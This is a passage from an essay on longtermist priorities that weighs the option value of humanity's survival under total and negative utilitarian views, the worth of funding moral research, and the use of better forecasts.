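If the chance of stopping is above about 43%, survival is good across the whole range, so the argument would solve the total utilitarian's problem. But, as Gloor's objection implies, the agents heading for C would probably be cruel or indifferent rather than wise and caring, and so would not want to stop. A 5% chance of stopping is therefore more realistic than 80%, and it barely changes the result. For this reason Rozendal, like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, judges the option value of survival to be small.

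The option can also do harm. Rozendal notes that a small group might use it to end a future that was going very well. If the chance of C is 10%, a 5% chance of losing B this way lowers expected value by 0.44 units, while an 80% chance of escaping C raises it by only 0.15.

For someone certain of the absolute negative view, even perfect successors would not make survival better than extinction in this example, because the best they could do is stop before any suffering occurs. The argument is stronger for someone unsure about ethics, since wiser people might discover which view is right. In that case, it is a better argument for keeping values open to change, and for preventing takeover by agents that can't be persuaded, than for survival alone.

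### Should we do more moral research first?

Research in ethics could help if the answer comes while there is still time to use it. The earlier funder has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the absolute negative view. If a point is worth the same on both views, careful alignment has the highest expected score, 72. If the funder learned which view was correct, they could choose pandemic prevention or conflict research accordingly and score 100 either way, a gain of 28 points.

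Knowing the answer for certain would therefore be worth up to 28% of the budget. If the research had a 10% chance of settling the question, it would be worth less than 4%. Waiting for the answer is harder to justify than paying for it. If the delay made the money more than 28% less effective, acting now would be better even if the research were free and certain to succeed. Rozendal likewise argues that we can't wait until moral uncertainty is resolved, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

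Decades of work on population ethics have not produced agreement, so agreement soon seems unlikely. A small amount of research could still be well worth funding, because few people do it and many funders could use the results. Narrower questions, such as how to put two views on a common scale, may also be easier to answer than which view is true.

Moral research can't help someone who is uncertain only about the future. Better forecasts can, but only if they could change that person's decision. Suppose the chance of C is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. A total utilitarian should already favor survival, which is worth +395 per point on average, and learning the true chance would raise this only to about +432. Someone who counts suffering ten times as much would otherwise do nothing, since survival is worth −550 per point on average on their view. Learning the true chance would raise their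 expected value from 0 to +301 per point.

DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where newly discovered considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods hold up best. Such tests could begin now, and the results might show how far to trust anyone's best guess about the chance of C.
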